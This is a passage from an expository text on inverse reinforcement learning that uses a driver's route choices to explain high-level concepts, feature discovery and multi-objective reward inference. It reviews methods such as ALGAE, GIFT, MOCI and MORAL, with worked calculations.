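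A high-level concept is a feature that people name and care about. The example of the driver's trip to the shop shows how it differs from other ways of describing a task.

| Kind of description | What it gives | Example from the driver's trip |
|---|---|---|
| Raw input | A sensor or motor reading | The brightness of one camera pixel |
| High-level concept | A measure of something people care about | The number of schools passed |
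| Subgoal | A state to reach on the way | Arriving at the bridge |
| Abstract action | A name for a whole series of movements | Overtaking the bus |

People care about subgoals and abstract actions too, but only as ways of getting the task done. If roadworks close the bridge, "get to the bridge" becomes a bad subgoal, but the driver still wants to keep travel time low.

Concepts also differ in breadth. Someone who carries a cup of coffee around a laptop rather than over it may want to keep coffee away from laptops, or to keep liquids away from electronics. Both objectives are high-level, but only the broader one applies to a glass of water and a tablet.

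### When the reward is shorter than the policy

Ng and Russell called the reward the most succinct definition of a task. Whether it is depends on the task.

To hold a steering wheel at a set angle $a^*$, a policy could turn the wheel at a speed of $k(a^* - a)$, where $a$ is the current angle and $k$ is a constant. A reward for the same task is $-(a - a^*)^2$. Both fit on one line, so the reward doesn't give a simpler description of the task, and an engineer who infers it then needs a planner and a model of the steering to recover the policy. The data also determine $k$ directly, but they don't uniquely determine the reward, because many different rewards can make the same linear policy optimal.

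A person might describe the reward for considerate driving in a few terms, such as minutes travelled, distance kept from cyclists and how often other drivers have to brake. But the policy has to cover every arrangement of cars, cyclists and junctions that the driver could meet, which no short list of rules can do.

However, the reward is short partly because it relies on concepts defined elsewhere. "Another driver had to brake" is a single term in the reward, but a program has to detect it from camera images, and the detector may be far longer than the reward. A policy could use the same detector, so a fair comparison includes it in the length of both. The reward for considerate driving is still shorter than the policy, but only once somebody has supplied the concepts.

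Without features designed for the task, a learned reward can simply restate the demonstrator's policy. *BC-IRL* (2023) raises this objection to maximum entropy fitting, which in that case tends to give high reward to the states the demonstrator visited. Such a reward reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour but may miss the point of the task. BC-IRL instead evaluates a reward by the policy that results from optimising it, and adjusts the reward to reduce the squared difference between that policy's actions and the expert's.

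Some evidence supports the claim that IOC has an advantage when the reward is short and the policy is long. Osa and colleagues describe a four-legged robot whose engineers recovered a cost function for footsteps from expert demonstrations, which let the robot plan its steps on different terrain. The reward can be long in absolute terms, as long as it is shorter than the policy. The most accurate reward in the Google Maps experiment had about 360 million parameters, but it was still more compact than a policy because the same values apply to every destination, while a policy would need a separate set of turns for each.

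The game of Go is a counterexample. Its reward is only a win or a loss, but a good policy for it is very complicated. AlphaGo, the program that beat a human Go master, had a policy network that its developers initialised from human demonstrations. They had no reason to infer a reward because the rules of the game already define it. So a further condition for using IOC is that people can't write the reward down themselves, for example because they can name the concepts but not the weights.

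Cloning can also be the better choice when the movement itself is the hard part of the task. Osa and co-workers taught a surgical robot to tie knots by learning a direct mapping from the situation to a trajectory. A reward for a tidy knot might be easy to state, but a planner would then have to find the thread movements that the expert had already shown. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* rightly claims only that a reward can be more informative than a policy in certain cases.

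### Where the concepts come from

The oldest way to get concepts is to have an engineer write code for each feature. This gives the engineer full control over what the reward can depend on, but the engineer has to think of everything that matters. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that waters plants. The pot affects how high the robot should hold the watering can, and a user may not think to list this.

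In other methods, people teach the robot features separately, before or while it learns the weights. They have done this by labelling places, steering the robot with a joystick, pushing its arm or correcting it in words. The person no longer has to program the feature, but must notice that it is missing and spend time teaching it, so Peng and colleagues consider these methods hard to scale.

Their own method, ALGAE, asks a language model to propose the missing features. It starts with a single feature, the distance to the goal, and then repeats these steps:

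1. Fit the weights to the demonstrations by maximum entropy.
2. Compute the best trajectory under the resulting reward.
3. Compare it with a demonstration, and stop if the two are close enough.
4. Otherwise, show both trajectories to the language model, GPT-4o, with a description of the task, and ask for one feature that explains the difference.
5. Ask the model to write code that computes this feature, add it to the list and return to the first step.

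The contrast between trajectories matters because the model lists too many features when given only a task description. For a robot in a cluttered room, it may propose the distance to every object. With only a few demonstrations, the weights then fit accidental patterns.

Peng and colleagues tested ALGAE on small grid worlds and on a simulated arm carrying coffee across a table. In each test, the reward depended on a feature missing from the initial list. The table shows the arm's results when the researchers moved the goal after training. A score of 1 means the best possible trajectory under the true reward, and 0 means the worst.

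| Missing feature | ALGAE | Model lists features, weights fitted | Model sets features and weights | Raw state only | Random trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to laptop | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Height above table | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Cup upright | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Distance to person | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

Each raw state consisted of 97 numbers, mostly joint positions and orientations, which together contained everything the reward depended on. Yet a reward learned directly from them did no better than picking a trajectory at random. This is good evidence that concepts help a reward generalize from a few demonstrations, though the experiment did not compare against a cloned policy.

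The language model alone scored slightly higher than ALGAE on distance to the person, although Peng and colleagues say that ALGAE beat the alternatives on every feature. The results come from only three random seeds, with standard errors as large as 0.17 in the table. On the grids, ALGAE had near-perfect scores of 0.99 to 1.00. It also did better than the language model alone on Spot, a legged robot with an arm, after three human demonstrations of each of three tasks.

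The third step has a more serious weakness. To decide whether the robot's trajectory was close enough to the demonstration, the researchers compared the two on the true features, which a real user's robot wouldn't have. This gave ALGAE information about whether something was still missing. Peng and colleagues suggest that a person could judge this instead. They also note that the method works only when the language model's predictions match what the user wants, so an unusual preference is likely to cause problems.

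### Carrying a concept to new objects

A feature such as "distance to the laptop" is readable, but it means nothing in a room with a tablet and no laptop. To handle such cases, *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu) keeps the learned reward unchanged and changes the description of the new scene. Before deployment, a language model compares demonstrations with other trajectories in the same scenes, such as the shortest path, and writes a sentence saying what the person seems to want. For the coffee cup, this might be "avoid liquids near water-sensitive electronics".

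When the robot meets new objects, the language model decides whether each one is relevant to that sentence. It matches a relevant object with a training object that played the same role, and marks the rest as distractors. With $\hat\omega$ for the inferred intent, $f_{\hat\omega}$ for the matching and $\xi'$ for a trajectory in the new scene, the robot uses

$$\tilde R(\xi' \mid \hat\omega) = R_\theta\left(f_{\hat\omega}(\xi')\right).$$

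If the robot learned to pack a paintbrush and the inferred intent is to pack art supplies, it scores modelling clay the same as a paintbrush. The robot should leave out a toothbrush, which has a similar name, and a dish scrubber, which has a similar shape, because neither is an art supply.

Amin and colleagues tested this on four tasks: carrying a mug, sweeping items away from a spill, packing a backpack and filling a drawer. They used more than 50 objects, with different ones for training and testing. For each scene, they used the learned reward to predict which of two trajectories a simulated person would prefer, over 250 pairs. They report that GIFT beat the next best method by 20% on the backpack and drawer tasks and by 7% on the other two. The other methods matched objects by appearance, by the wording of their descriptions, or with a language model that was not given an inferred intent.

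The matching methods still performed worse than GIFT when the researchers gave them the best possible similarity threshold, chosen using the test answers. Changing the threshold only replaced one kind of mistake with another. A paper ring looks and sounds like a diamond ring, while a laptop, which is also valuable, doesn't resemble a ring. In a smaller test with a physical robot arm, GIFT favoured the clay for the art bag and an iPhone for the drawer of valuables.

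Amin and colleagues also prove a bound on the error from matching. If the reward changes by at most $L$ times the dissimilarity between two states, the error over a trajectory is at most $L$ times the total dissimilarity between the new states and their matches. But the language model judges the similarity, and the bound compares the result with the learned reward rather than the person's true reward, so it doesn't limit the error from misjudging the person's intent. The researchers acknowledge that the model may choose too broad or too narrow an intent, and that GIFT doesn't yet abstain when it is uncertain.

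GIFT also moves part of the goal out of the reward. The weights still refer to a paintbrush, but the meaning of "art supplies" depends on how the language model classifies each new object, so someone who reads only the weights would miss that part of the goal.

### Learning concepts and rewards together

In *Generalized Inverse Planning*, Xie, Gao and Zhu (2020) tried to learn both the concepts and the reward from demonstrations. They wanted concepts that don't refer to particular objects, which logicians call lifted concepts. For example, "symmetric" can apply to anything with two matching parts, not only to left and right sleeves. This matters for folding laundry because the outlines of a T-shirt and a hoodie have different numbers of edges, so a fixed list of features for one doesn't fit the other.

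The method uses two nested loops. The outer loop builds candidate concepts from a small grammar, which combines basic properties and relations with words such as "all", "some", "number of", "maximum" and "average". It begins with the simplest candidates and adds whichever best separates the demonstrations from the program's own plans. When the improvement becomes too small, it moves on to more complex candidates.

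The inner loop learns a score $g(s)$ from the chosen concepts. The score should rise from each state to the next as the demonstrator makes progress. For a plan with $m$ states, the method measures this with Kendall's rank correlation,

$$\tau = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{j<k} d(s_j, s_k),$$

where $d$ is 1 if the later state has the higher score, −1 if it has the lower score and 0 if they tie. Suppose a plan for folding a shirt passes through four states, which make six pairs. If the score rises throughout, $\tau$ is 1. If one pair is in the wrong order, $\tau$ is $(5-1)/6$, or about 0.67. The reward for a state therefore depends on the states before it, unlike the rewards in an ordinary MDP. This lets it express that the sleeves should go in before the shirt is halved.

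Xie and colleagues reduce the work of choosing concepts, but people still have to supply the grammar and basic properties that the concepts are built from, and the planner needs a symbolic model of each new environment. The reward also uses only the order of the scores, not the size of the gaps between them. That suits a task with a proper sequence of steps better than it suits the driver, who has to trade off minutes against schools.

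### When the learner and the demonstrator see different things

All of these methods can fail if the demonstrator and the learner represent the task differently. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) imagine a person who stands in a bike lane without knowing what it is. An observer who assumes she knows it is a bike lane may conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her.

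They call a person's simplified picture of a task a construal. Standard IOC, in its Bayesian form, works out how probable each reward $R$ is given a demonstration $\zeta$:

$$P(R \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R)\,P(R).$$

To calculate $P(\zeta \mid R)$, it assumes that the demonstrator planned with the true transition function $T$, which says where each action leads. If she actually planned with a different one, $\tilde T$, the formula can give the wrong reward even when a computer evaluates it exactly. More demonstrations of the same kind may only make the wrong answer more certain. Rane and colleagues propose inferring both unknowns together:

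$$P(R, \tilde T \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde T)\,P(R, \tilde T).$$

They also give a limit on the damage from ignoring the construal. Suppose one agent learns from the demonstrations with the construal taken into account, and another learns without it. The difference between the total rewards that their policies earn in the true task is at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,|R|_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_{s,a}\left\|T(\cdot \mid s,a) - \tilde T(\cdot \mid s,a)\right\|_1.$$

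The last factor is the largest mismatch between an action's true effect and the effect the demonstrator expects. It reaches its maximum of 2 when, for example, she mistakes an open door for a wall. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the limit is then 180. But two policies in such a task can differ in value by at most 20, so the limit is too loose to rule out any error, though this doesn't show that large errors happen.

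Rane and co-workers therefore looked for such errors in a simulation. A person in a maze could walk to a pink goal or a yellow one. Solid blocks stood in the way, but some had lighter squares, called notches, that a person could walk through. In one scenario, the demonstrator preferred pink but didn't realise that the notches were open. She reached pink in one of three mazes and settled for yellow in the other two, where she saw no way to reach pink.

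The standard method confidently inferred that she preferred yellow. The method that also inferred her construal correctly identified her preference as pink. The two methods performed equally well when the demonstrator understood notches.

The researchers then showed replays of the same routes to 100 people and asked them what each walker preferred. In the hard scenario 70% answered correctly, and in each of the other three at least 98% did. Across the four scenarios, people's average answers correlated at 0.97 with those of the method that inferred construals and at 0.76 with those of the standard method.

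Four points are very few for a correlation. The instructions had also told participants that walkers may overlook notches, and that walkers always choose their preferred goal if they think they can reach it. So the experiment shows that people can reason about a construal once they know what the misunderstanding might be, but it is weaker evidence that they would think of it unprompted. The learning method had the same advantage, because the researchers had built the one possible misunderstanding into it. They acknowledge that countless others are possible on a real street.

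### Schools and speed bumps

An observer can also go wrong when the demonstrator understands the streets perfectly, if two concepts always occur together. Suppose that the school street on route A has speed bumps, and that there are none on routes B and C. The reward now has a third term:

$$R = w_{\text{min}} \times \text{minutes} + w_{\text{school}} \times \text{schools} + w_{\text{bump}} \times \text{streets with bumps}.$$

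The driver's ten trips still give a weight of −0.139 per minute. But whenever she passes a school she also drives over speed bumps, so the trips determine only the sum of the other two weights:

$$w_{\text{school}} + w_{\text{bump}} = -\ln 12 \approx -2.485.$$

She would drive about 18 extra minutes to avoid the pair, but we can't tell from her trips how much of that is to avoid the school, and more trips on the same three routes wouldn't help. She may care about children's safety, or about her car's suspension.

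The difference matters as soon as the streets change. Suppose the car has to choose between B, which takes 25 minutes, and a new route that takes 22 minutes and passes a school with no speed bumps. The maximum entropy model predicts that she would take the new route on about 11% of trips if the whole penalty belongs to the school, and on 60% if it all belongs to the bumps.

Gradient ascent from zero still produces definite weights. The two features have identical values in the data, so their weights move together and each ends at about −1.24. The weights are equal only because both started at zero, so they are not evidence that a school and a set of bumps are equally bad, each worth 9 minutes.

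### Asking about what the demonstrations left out

One remedy is to let the agent ask the demonstrator questions. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a person who teaches a robot arm to carry coffee. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and her movements pass a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell from these demonstrations whether she doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy to pay attention to it.

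Merker and co-workers express this by giving each feature its own level of attention, $\beta_i$, as well as its weight $\theta_i$:

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\right).$$

If $\beta_i$ is near zero, every value of $\theta_i$ explains the demonstrations equally well. The robot therefore looks for features that the demonstrator may have neglected, assuming that people keep a feature steady when they attend to it and let it vary when they don't. It measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations, compares these measurements with those from simulated demonstrators who attended to different sets of features, and picks the set that the demonstrator most probably neglected.

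The robot names these features using a sentence template, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations. When it fits the weights, it relies on the new demonstrations for the features it named and on the original ones for the rest. The language model GPT-5.2 removes irrelevant features beforehand so that the robot doesn't ask about the fruit on the table.

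In simulation, the robot started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, then received up to five more. It generally recovered the reward faster with targeted questions than with questions about random features. The advantage varied by feature, partly because a demonstrator who neglected the cup's height could still keep it low by chance.

Twelve people also took part in a study with a physical Franka arm. Each gave demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot perform the task badly, and after hearing which feature it was uncertain about. The table shows the average results, with reward on a scale from 0 to 1 and workload measured by a standard questionnaire.

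| Condition | Change in reward | Workload | Participants who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Watching the robot | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Named feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Only naming the feature improved the reward, a statistically significant difference from the other conditions. But the gain was small, and most of it seems to come from the weighting. When the researchers treated all demonstrations alike, the reward in the named-feature condition fell by 0.017. When they applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The differences in workload and preference weren't significant either.

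The question changed what people demonstrated. Participants who heard the feature's name mostly reported concentrating on it, while those who watched the robot often misjudged what it had got wrong. However, the robot always named the correct feature in this study, so participants never had to deal with a mistaken question. Only the simulations tested whether the robot can choose the right feature to ask about.

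The method would probably miss the driver's speed bumps. Both features are 1 on one trip in ten and 0 on the rest, so they vary equally little, and the robot would conclude that she attends to both. Merker and colleagues assume that features vary independently once the robot knows which ones the person attended to, though they acknowledge that real features are often correlated. The driver's trips leave the weights undetermined because the two features always occur together, and the test is designed to detect features that a person neglects.

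The car could still ask her directly whether she minds speed bumps. As an extension, Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot first ask whether a feature matters and only then request demonstrations. If the car asks for more trips instead, it has to offer her a street with speed bumps and no school, or one with a school and no speed bumps.

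## Rewards with several objectives

According to the second premise, a reward built from high-level concepts can capture what a task demands, including the balance between several objectives. The driver's reward balances two objectives by equating one school with about 18 minutes. But it gives each trip a single number, which doesn't show how the trip did on either objective. Researchers who study the balance itself score each objective separately.

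### Scores, weights and trade-offs

In a multi-objective MDP, the reward is a list of $m$ numbers, one for each objective, written $\mathbf{r}(s,a) = (r_1, \ldots, r_m)$. The value of a policy is then a list as well:

$$\mathbf{J}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbf{r}(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

The driver's two objectives are to spend few minutes and pass few schools. Each route's score lists its minutes and schools as negative numbers, so higher is better. Route A scores (−20, −1), route B (−25, 0) and route C (−30, 0).

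Scalarisation turns such a list into one number, usually by taking a weighted sum, $w \cdot \mathbf{J}(\pi)$, with no negative weights.

Some policies can be compared without weighting the objectives. One policy dominates another if it scores at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. B dominates C because it is 5 minutes faster and passes no more schools than C. A and B are both on the front because A is faster and B avoids the school.

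The convex coverage set contains the policies on the front that are best under some weighted sum of the objectives. Policy A is best if a school counts for less than 5 minutes, and policy B if it counts for more, so both are in the set.

She took route C on three trips out of ten, although B scores higher under any weights that give time some value. The maximum entropy model treats those trips as inconsistent choices. But suppose C runs along the river and she enjoys the view. With scenery as a third objective, C scores (−30, 0, 1) and joins the Pareto front. The weight of −0.139 per minute came entirely from how often she chose C over B, so if she took C for the view, both that weight and the figure of 18 minutes are wrong.

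Work on rewards with several objectives often treats three problems as one, but they are distinct in the driver's case. If everyone knows that she cares about travel time and schools, only the weights on those objectives are missing. If nobody has thought of the river, an objective is missing. If her husband uses the same car and wants different things from it, somebody has to decide how much the car should follow each person's preferences.

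### Weights when demonstrators differ

Maximum entropy IOC already estimates weights on known objectives, but it assumes that all the demonstrations share one reward. If half the trips come from someone in a hurry and half from someone who likes to travel along the river, the fitted weights may not match either person's preferences.

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, tackle this case. Their method, MOCI, sorts unlabelled demonstrations into $K$ types of demonstrator and fits separate weights $w_k$ to each type. It also looks for a set $C$ of forbidden states that everyone avoids. Each type follows the maximum entropy model, except that any trajectory through a forbidden state has probability zero, so the partition function $Z$ adds up only the permitted trajectories. MOCI then repeats three steps:

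1. For each demonstration, calculate how probable it is that each type produced it. If the two types are equally common, and one would take a given trip 30% of the time and the other 10%, the first type gets a probability of 75%.
2. Update each type's weights by maximum entropy, counting every demonstration in proportion to these probabilities.
3. Among the states that no demonstrator visited, find the one whose removal most increases the likelihood of all the demonstrations. Add it to $C$, and continue until the gain falls below a threshold.

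Forbidding an unvisited state removes every path through it from $Z$. This can raise the likelihood of the observed trips but never lower it, so only the threshold distinguishes a state that is really forbidden from one that nobody happened to visit. The same ambiguity came up with the school on route A. If the driver had never passed it, the fitted weight would have amounted to a ban.

Shah and colleagues tested MOCI on small grids with several kinds of terrain. They simulated ten demonstrations from a walker who preferred grass and ten from one who preferred rocks, neither of whom could enter water. MOCI received the demonstrations shuffled together and gave each walker a strong positive weight on its preferred terrain and a negative weight on the other's. It correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also wrongly marked several ordinary squares as forbidden that neither walker had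 visited.

On a 5-by-5 grid, the mean squared error of the inferred constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume a single type of demonstrator. However, another test in the paper suggests that separating the types contributed little to this result. Over 50 runs, the error was 0.0233 when MOCI fitted two types and 0.0267 when it fitted one set of weights to all demonstrators. Fitting two types made a typical demonstration only about 3% more probable. The test did not measure the accuracy of the weights, where separating the types ought to matter most.

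MOCI also needs an engineer to specify the number of types, which is rarely obvious in real data. Because MOCI can represent only absolute bans, it can't model a speed limit that people mostly respect and sometimes break.

### An objective missing from the score

An agent's reward may cover most of its task but omit one objective that people would expect it to respect. In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) studied this case in the video game Pac-Man. The player earns 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 500 if a ghost catches Pac-Man and 1 for every step. Eating a capsule makes the ghosts "scared" for a while, and eating a scared ghost earns 200 points. The researchers decided that a well-behaved player should not eat ghosts, and they conveyed this to the agent only through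 100 demonstrations by a player who avoided eating them.

The demonstrator was a program trained with a penalty of 1,000 points for each ghost eaten. To imitate human error, the researchers made it act at random on 3% of its moves. They then applied Abbeel and Ng's algorithm with four features. As a check, they also ran the algorithm on 100 games by a program that played only for points. Only the ratios within each column of the table matter.

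| Feature | Points in the game | Weight learned from ordinary play | Weight learned from play that avoids ghosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot eaten | 10 | 2.44 | 2.84 |
| Game won | 500 | 138.80 | 55.07 |
| Ghost eaten | 200 | 282.49 | −970.59 |
| Game lost | −500 | −949.17 | −234.34 |

The large negative weight on ghosts shows that the algorithm found the missing rule. But it could do so only because the researchers had already listed "ghost eaten" as a feature, so the algorithm just had to learn its weight from the demonstrations. If nobody has listed the river as a feature, this method can't discover that the driver likes it.

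The check also shows how misleading readable weights can be. Noothigattu and colleagues say that the weights learned from ordinary play lead to almost the same optimal behaviour as the real scoring. Yet under the learned weights, eating a ghost is worth twice as much as winning, while in the real scoring it is worth two-fifths as much. Both sets of weights reward eating ghosts and winning, and in this maze Pac-Man can usually do both.

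The researchers trained one policy on each of the two rewards. The policy trained on the game's own points averaged 1,675.86 over 100 games, out of a possible 2,170 in this maze. The policy trained on the learned reward averaged 1,268.52 and ate 0.03 ghosts per game. The maximum score without eating ghosts was 1,370.

To combine the two policies, they used a contextual bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among a few options on the basis of the current situation and learns from the results. At every step it hands control to one of the two policies. The only thing it knows about the game is the distance to the nearest scared ghost. If a step earns $r^R$ in the game and $r^C$ under the learned reward, and leads to state $s'$, the bandit receives

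$$\lambda\left(r^C + \gamma V^C(s')\right) + (1-\lambda)\left(r^R + \gamma V^R(s')\right).$$

The terms $V^C$ and $V^R$ are the values of the next state under the two policies. With them, the bandit's choice depends on a move's later results as well as its immediate one. A person sets $\lambda$ between 0, which uses only points, and 1, which uses only the learned reward.

With moderate values of $\lambda$, the bandit learned to use the points policy until Pac-Man ate a capsule, then switch to the ghost-avoiding policy until the ghosts recovered. This is sensible because Pac-Man can only break the rule while a ghost is scared. Noothigattu and colleagues preferred switching between policies over adding the rewards together because an observer can see which policy is in control at any moment, though this may not be enough to understand the agent's goal.

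Pac-Man was an easy test of combining objectives. The ghost-avoiding policy alone came within about 100 points of the maximum score without ghosts, so switching could add little.

The outcome was also very sensitive to $\lambda$. Up to 0.215, the agent ate many ghosts, and from 0.22 upwards it ate almost none. A rough calculation explains the abrupt change. Each ghost is worth 200 points in the game and, after the researchers rescaled the learned weights, about −930 under the learned reward. If nothing else mattered, eating a ghost would lower the combined reward once $\lambda$ passed $200/1{,}130$, or about 0.18. Since this threshold is the same for every ghost, the agent's behaviour changes all at once, and the person who sets $\lambda$ has little gradual control over it on this task.

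### When several people want different things

*MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) combines rewards instead of switching between policies. It runs adversarial IRL separately on each expert's demonstrations to learn one neural reward per expert. It then divides each reward by the magnitude of the total reward that a policy imitating that expert receives, so that no reward dominates just because its numbers are larger.

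The remaining task is to weight the experts. MORAL keeps a probability distribution over the possible weights, starting with all non-negative weights up to a fixed size equally likely. It trains the agent on the average of the weighted rewards, shows a person two of the agent's recent trajectories, asks which is better, and updates the distribution. It then repeats the process. The update assumes that a person with weights $w$ prefers $\tau_i$ to $\tau_j$ with probability

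$$P(\tau_i \succ \tau_j \mid w) = \frac{e^{\,w \cdot \mathbf{r}(\tau_i)}}{e^{\,w \cdot \mathbf{r}(\tau_i)} + e^{\,w \cdot \mathbf{r}(\tau_j)}},$$

which is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons.

Suppose the car has learned one reward from the driver and another from her husband. Her weight is either 0.8 or 0.2, with equal probability, and his is the remainder. One trip is worth 1 to her and 0 to him, and another is the reverse. If the person answering picks her trip, the probability that her weight is 0.8 rises from 50% to 65%. One answer reveals little, so MORAL looks for the pair of trajectories that maximises

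$$\min\left(\mathbb{E}_w\left[1 - P(\tau_i \succ \tau_j \mid w)\right],\; \mathbb{E}_w\left[1 - P(\tau_j \succ \tau_i \mid w)\right]\right).$$

Whichever answer comes back, such a question rules out a large share of the possible weights.

A theorem explains what kind of compromise the agent reaches. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and is zero when they are identical. Each expert's reward $r_i$ defines a maximum entropy distribution $p_i$ over trajectories. If the weights add up to 1, then

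$$\sum_i w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p_i) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \Big(\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \sum_i w_i\, r_i(s_t, a_t)\Big)\right] + \sum_i w_i \log Z_i.$$

The last term doesn't depend on the agent's policy. So an agent that maximises the weighted reward plus the entropy of its actions also minimises the weighted average of its divergences from the experts.

This compromise differs from taking turns. The driver takes routes A, B and C on 10%, 60% and 30% of trips. Suppose her husband, who is usually in a hurry but also likes the river, takes them on 60%, 10% and 30%. If they took turns choosing, the car would take A on 35% of trips, B on 35% and C on 30%. With equal weights, the compromise with the smallest average divergence is found by multiplying their probabilities for each route, taking the square root and rescaling, which gives 31%, 31% and 38%. Route C, the river road,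 is neither person's favourite, but it becomes the most common choice because neither of them minds it much.

Peschl and colleagues tested the method on two grid worlds, with simulated experts and simulated answers. In the smaller one, Emergency, an agent has 75 steps on a 6-by-6 grid with six lost people. A hand-written reward gives the agent points for standing at a fire extinguisher and none for rescuing people. The researchers learned a second reward from 50 demonstrations by a program that rescued as many people as possible. Because there was only one expert, this test resembles the Pac-Man problem more than a disagreement between people. The simulated answers always favoured rescuing more people, and favoured more firefighting only when the number rescued was equal.

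| Method | Questions | People rescued, out of 6 | Firefighting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORAL | 25 | 5.76 | 40.08 |
| One reward learned from comparisons alone | 1,000 | 5.62 | 12.32 |

The rival method didn't have the demonstrations or an effective way to use the hand-written reward, so the researchers gave it extra questions. The result shows that separate rewards plus a few questions can replace many questions, but not that MORAL uses the same information better than the rival method.

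In Delivery, the larger world, the objectives conflict because the agent has 50 steps on a 16-by-16 grid, far too few to do everything. The agent receives a hand-written reward for delivering packages. One expert demonstrates helping people and the other cleaning dirty tiles, while both avoid stepping on vases. The researchers tried every combination of priorities from 1 to 3 for delivering, helping and cleaning, and trained a separate agent for each with 25 questions. Most agents divided their work in close to the requested proportions, and few of the resulting policies dominated one another.

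The agents tended to avoid vases when the experts' rewards had enough weight, even though none of the questions concerned vases. Agents that put more weight on deliveries broke more vases, because the delivery reward doesn't depend on vases. In another test, the researchers removed the delivery reward and answered every question in favour of breaking more vases, but the number of broken vases still fell during training. Both experts avoided vases, and the weights can't be negative, so no combination of the experts' rewards could favour breaking them. Peschl and colleagues acknowledge that this protection holds only if each of the combined rewards is safe on the point in question.

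Real people would answer less consistently than these simulations. When the researchers replaced one answer in ten with a random one, the agents matched the requested proportions noticeably less well. But even with three random answers in ten, the agents did slightly better with questions MORAL chose than with randomly chosen questions that were answered perfectly.

One person answers all the questions, and those answers set the weights, so the method doesn't settle whose priorities should come first. In the driver's household, the car would learn what each of them wants, but only one of them would answer the questions about how to trade the two off. Dividing each reward by what its own expert earns puts the two on a common scale, but that scale is a convention and can't show whether she cares about schools more than he cares about being late.

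### Leaving the choice until later

*Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (Kim, Yoo and Woo, 2024) starts with two sets of demonstrations, each from an expert who favours a different objective, such as speed or energy efficiency. It aims to produce a range of policies between the two, so that a user can pick one after training instead of having to choose during it.

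Imitating blends of the two sets of demonstrations, mixed in different proportions, tends to produce an average of the experts' actions instead of the best compromise. The new method first learns a reward and a policy from each expert. It then learns further rewards, each at a set distance from the two found in the previous round, and trains a policy on each. It repeats this to fill in the range between the two experts. Finally, it trains a single model that takes the user's preference as an input and reproduces all the policies. Kim and colleagues also prove a bound on how much total reward a policy can lose, and this bound shrinks as the policy's learned reward gets closer to the two experts' rewards.

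They measured the results by hypervolume, the size of the region of scores that a set of policies dominates. On a simulated car task, their policies reached 5.37 and the final combined model reached 5.89, compared with 5.01 for the best of the earlier imitation methods. The user must still choose a point on the range, but can see the alternatives first and change the choice later.

### What a weighted sum leaves out

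All these methods add up weighted scores, which can't represent some reasonable preferences. Suppose the driver can take the motorway, a country road or the river road. Out of 10 for speed and scenery, the motorway scores (10, 0), the country road (4, 4) and the river road (0, 10). None dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front.

Give speed a weight of $w$ and scenery $1-w$. The country road then scores 4 whatever $w$ is, while the better of the other two always scores at least 5:

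$$\max\left(10w,\; 10(1-w)\right) \ge 5 > 4.$$

No weights make the country road best, so it lies outside the convex coverage set.

Now suppose she takes the country road every time because she wants some speed and some scenery. If the maximum entropy model doesn't allow negative weights, the best fit sets both weights to zero, which would mean that she doesn't care about speed or scenery and picks a road at random. If the model allows negative weights, both fall without limit, because the country road has the lowest total of the three, 8 compared with 10. The fitted reward then implies that she dislikes both speed and scenery, and a car using it would choose a slow, ugly road scoring (1, 1) over any of the three. Adding more of her trips to the data wouldn't correct either error.

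A different rule, which judges each trip by its lower score, would describe her well. It gives the three roads 0, 4 and 0, so the country road ranks highest.

The example is weaker if only her average scores matter to her. If she tossed a coin each time between the motorway and the river road, her trips would average (5, 5), which beats the country road's (4, 4) on both objectives. Always taking the country road would then be a mistake, and a weighted sum would lose nothing by ruling it out. In general, if an agent can choose at random between policies, weighted sums can reach the best achievable averages. Even then, the weights give it no reason to balance the objectives. With equal weights, the motorway, the river road and every mixture of the two score exactly 5.

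So the objection depends on whether each trip has to be balanced or only the average. Under the lower-score rule, the coin toss scores 5 if she applies the rule to her average trip, but 0 if she applies it to each trip and then takes the average. Many tasks require balance in each episode. For example, a car that drives recklessly on half its trips and very slowly on the other half doesn't balance speed and safety on any trip.

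Other scalarisation rules have their own drawbacks. In *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert favour a rule that magnifies losses on any objective more than gains, so that a large gain on one can't easily offset a large loss on another. Other options are to require a minimum score on one objective before considering the next, or to rank the objectives strictly. If such a rule applies to the totals for a whole trip, the best next action depends on what the agent has already collected, so a planner has to keep running totals. IOC would have to infer the shape of the rule as well as the weights, and demonstrations often don't determine even the weights.

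### Whether one number is enough

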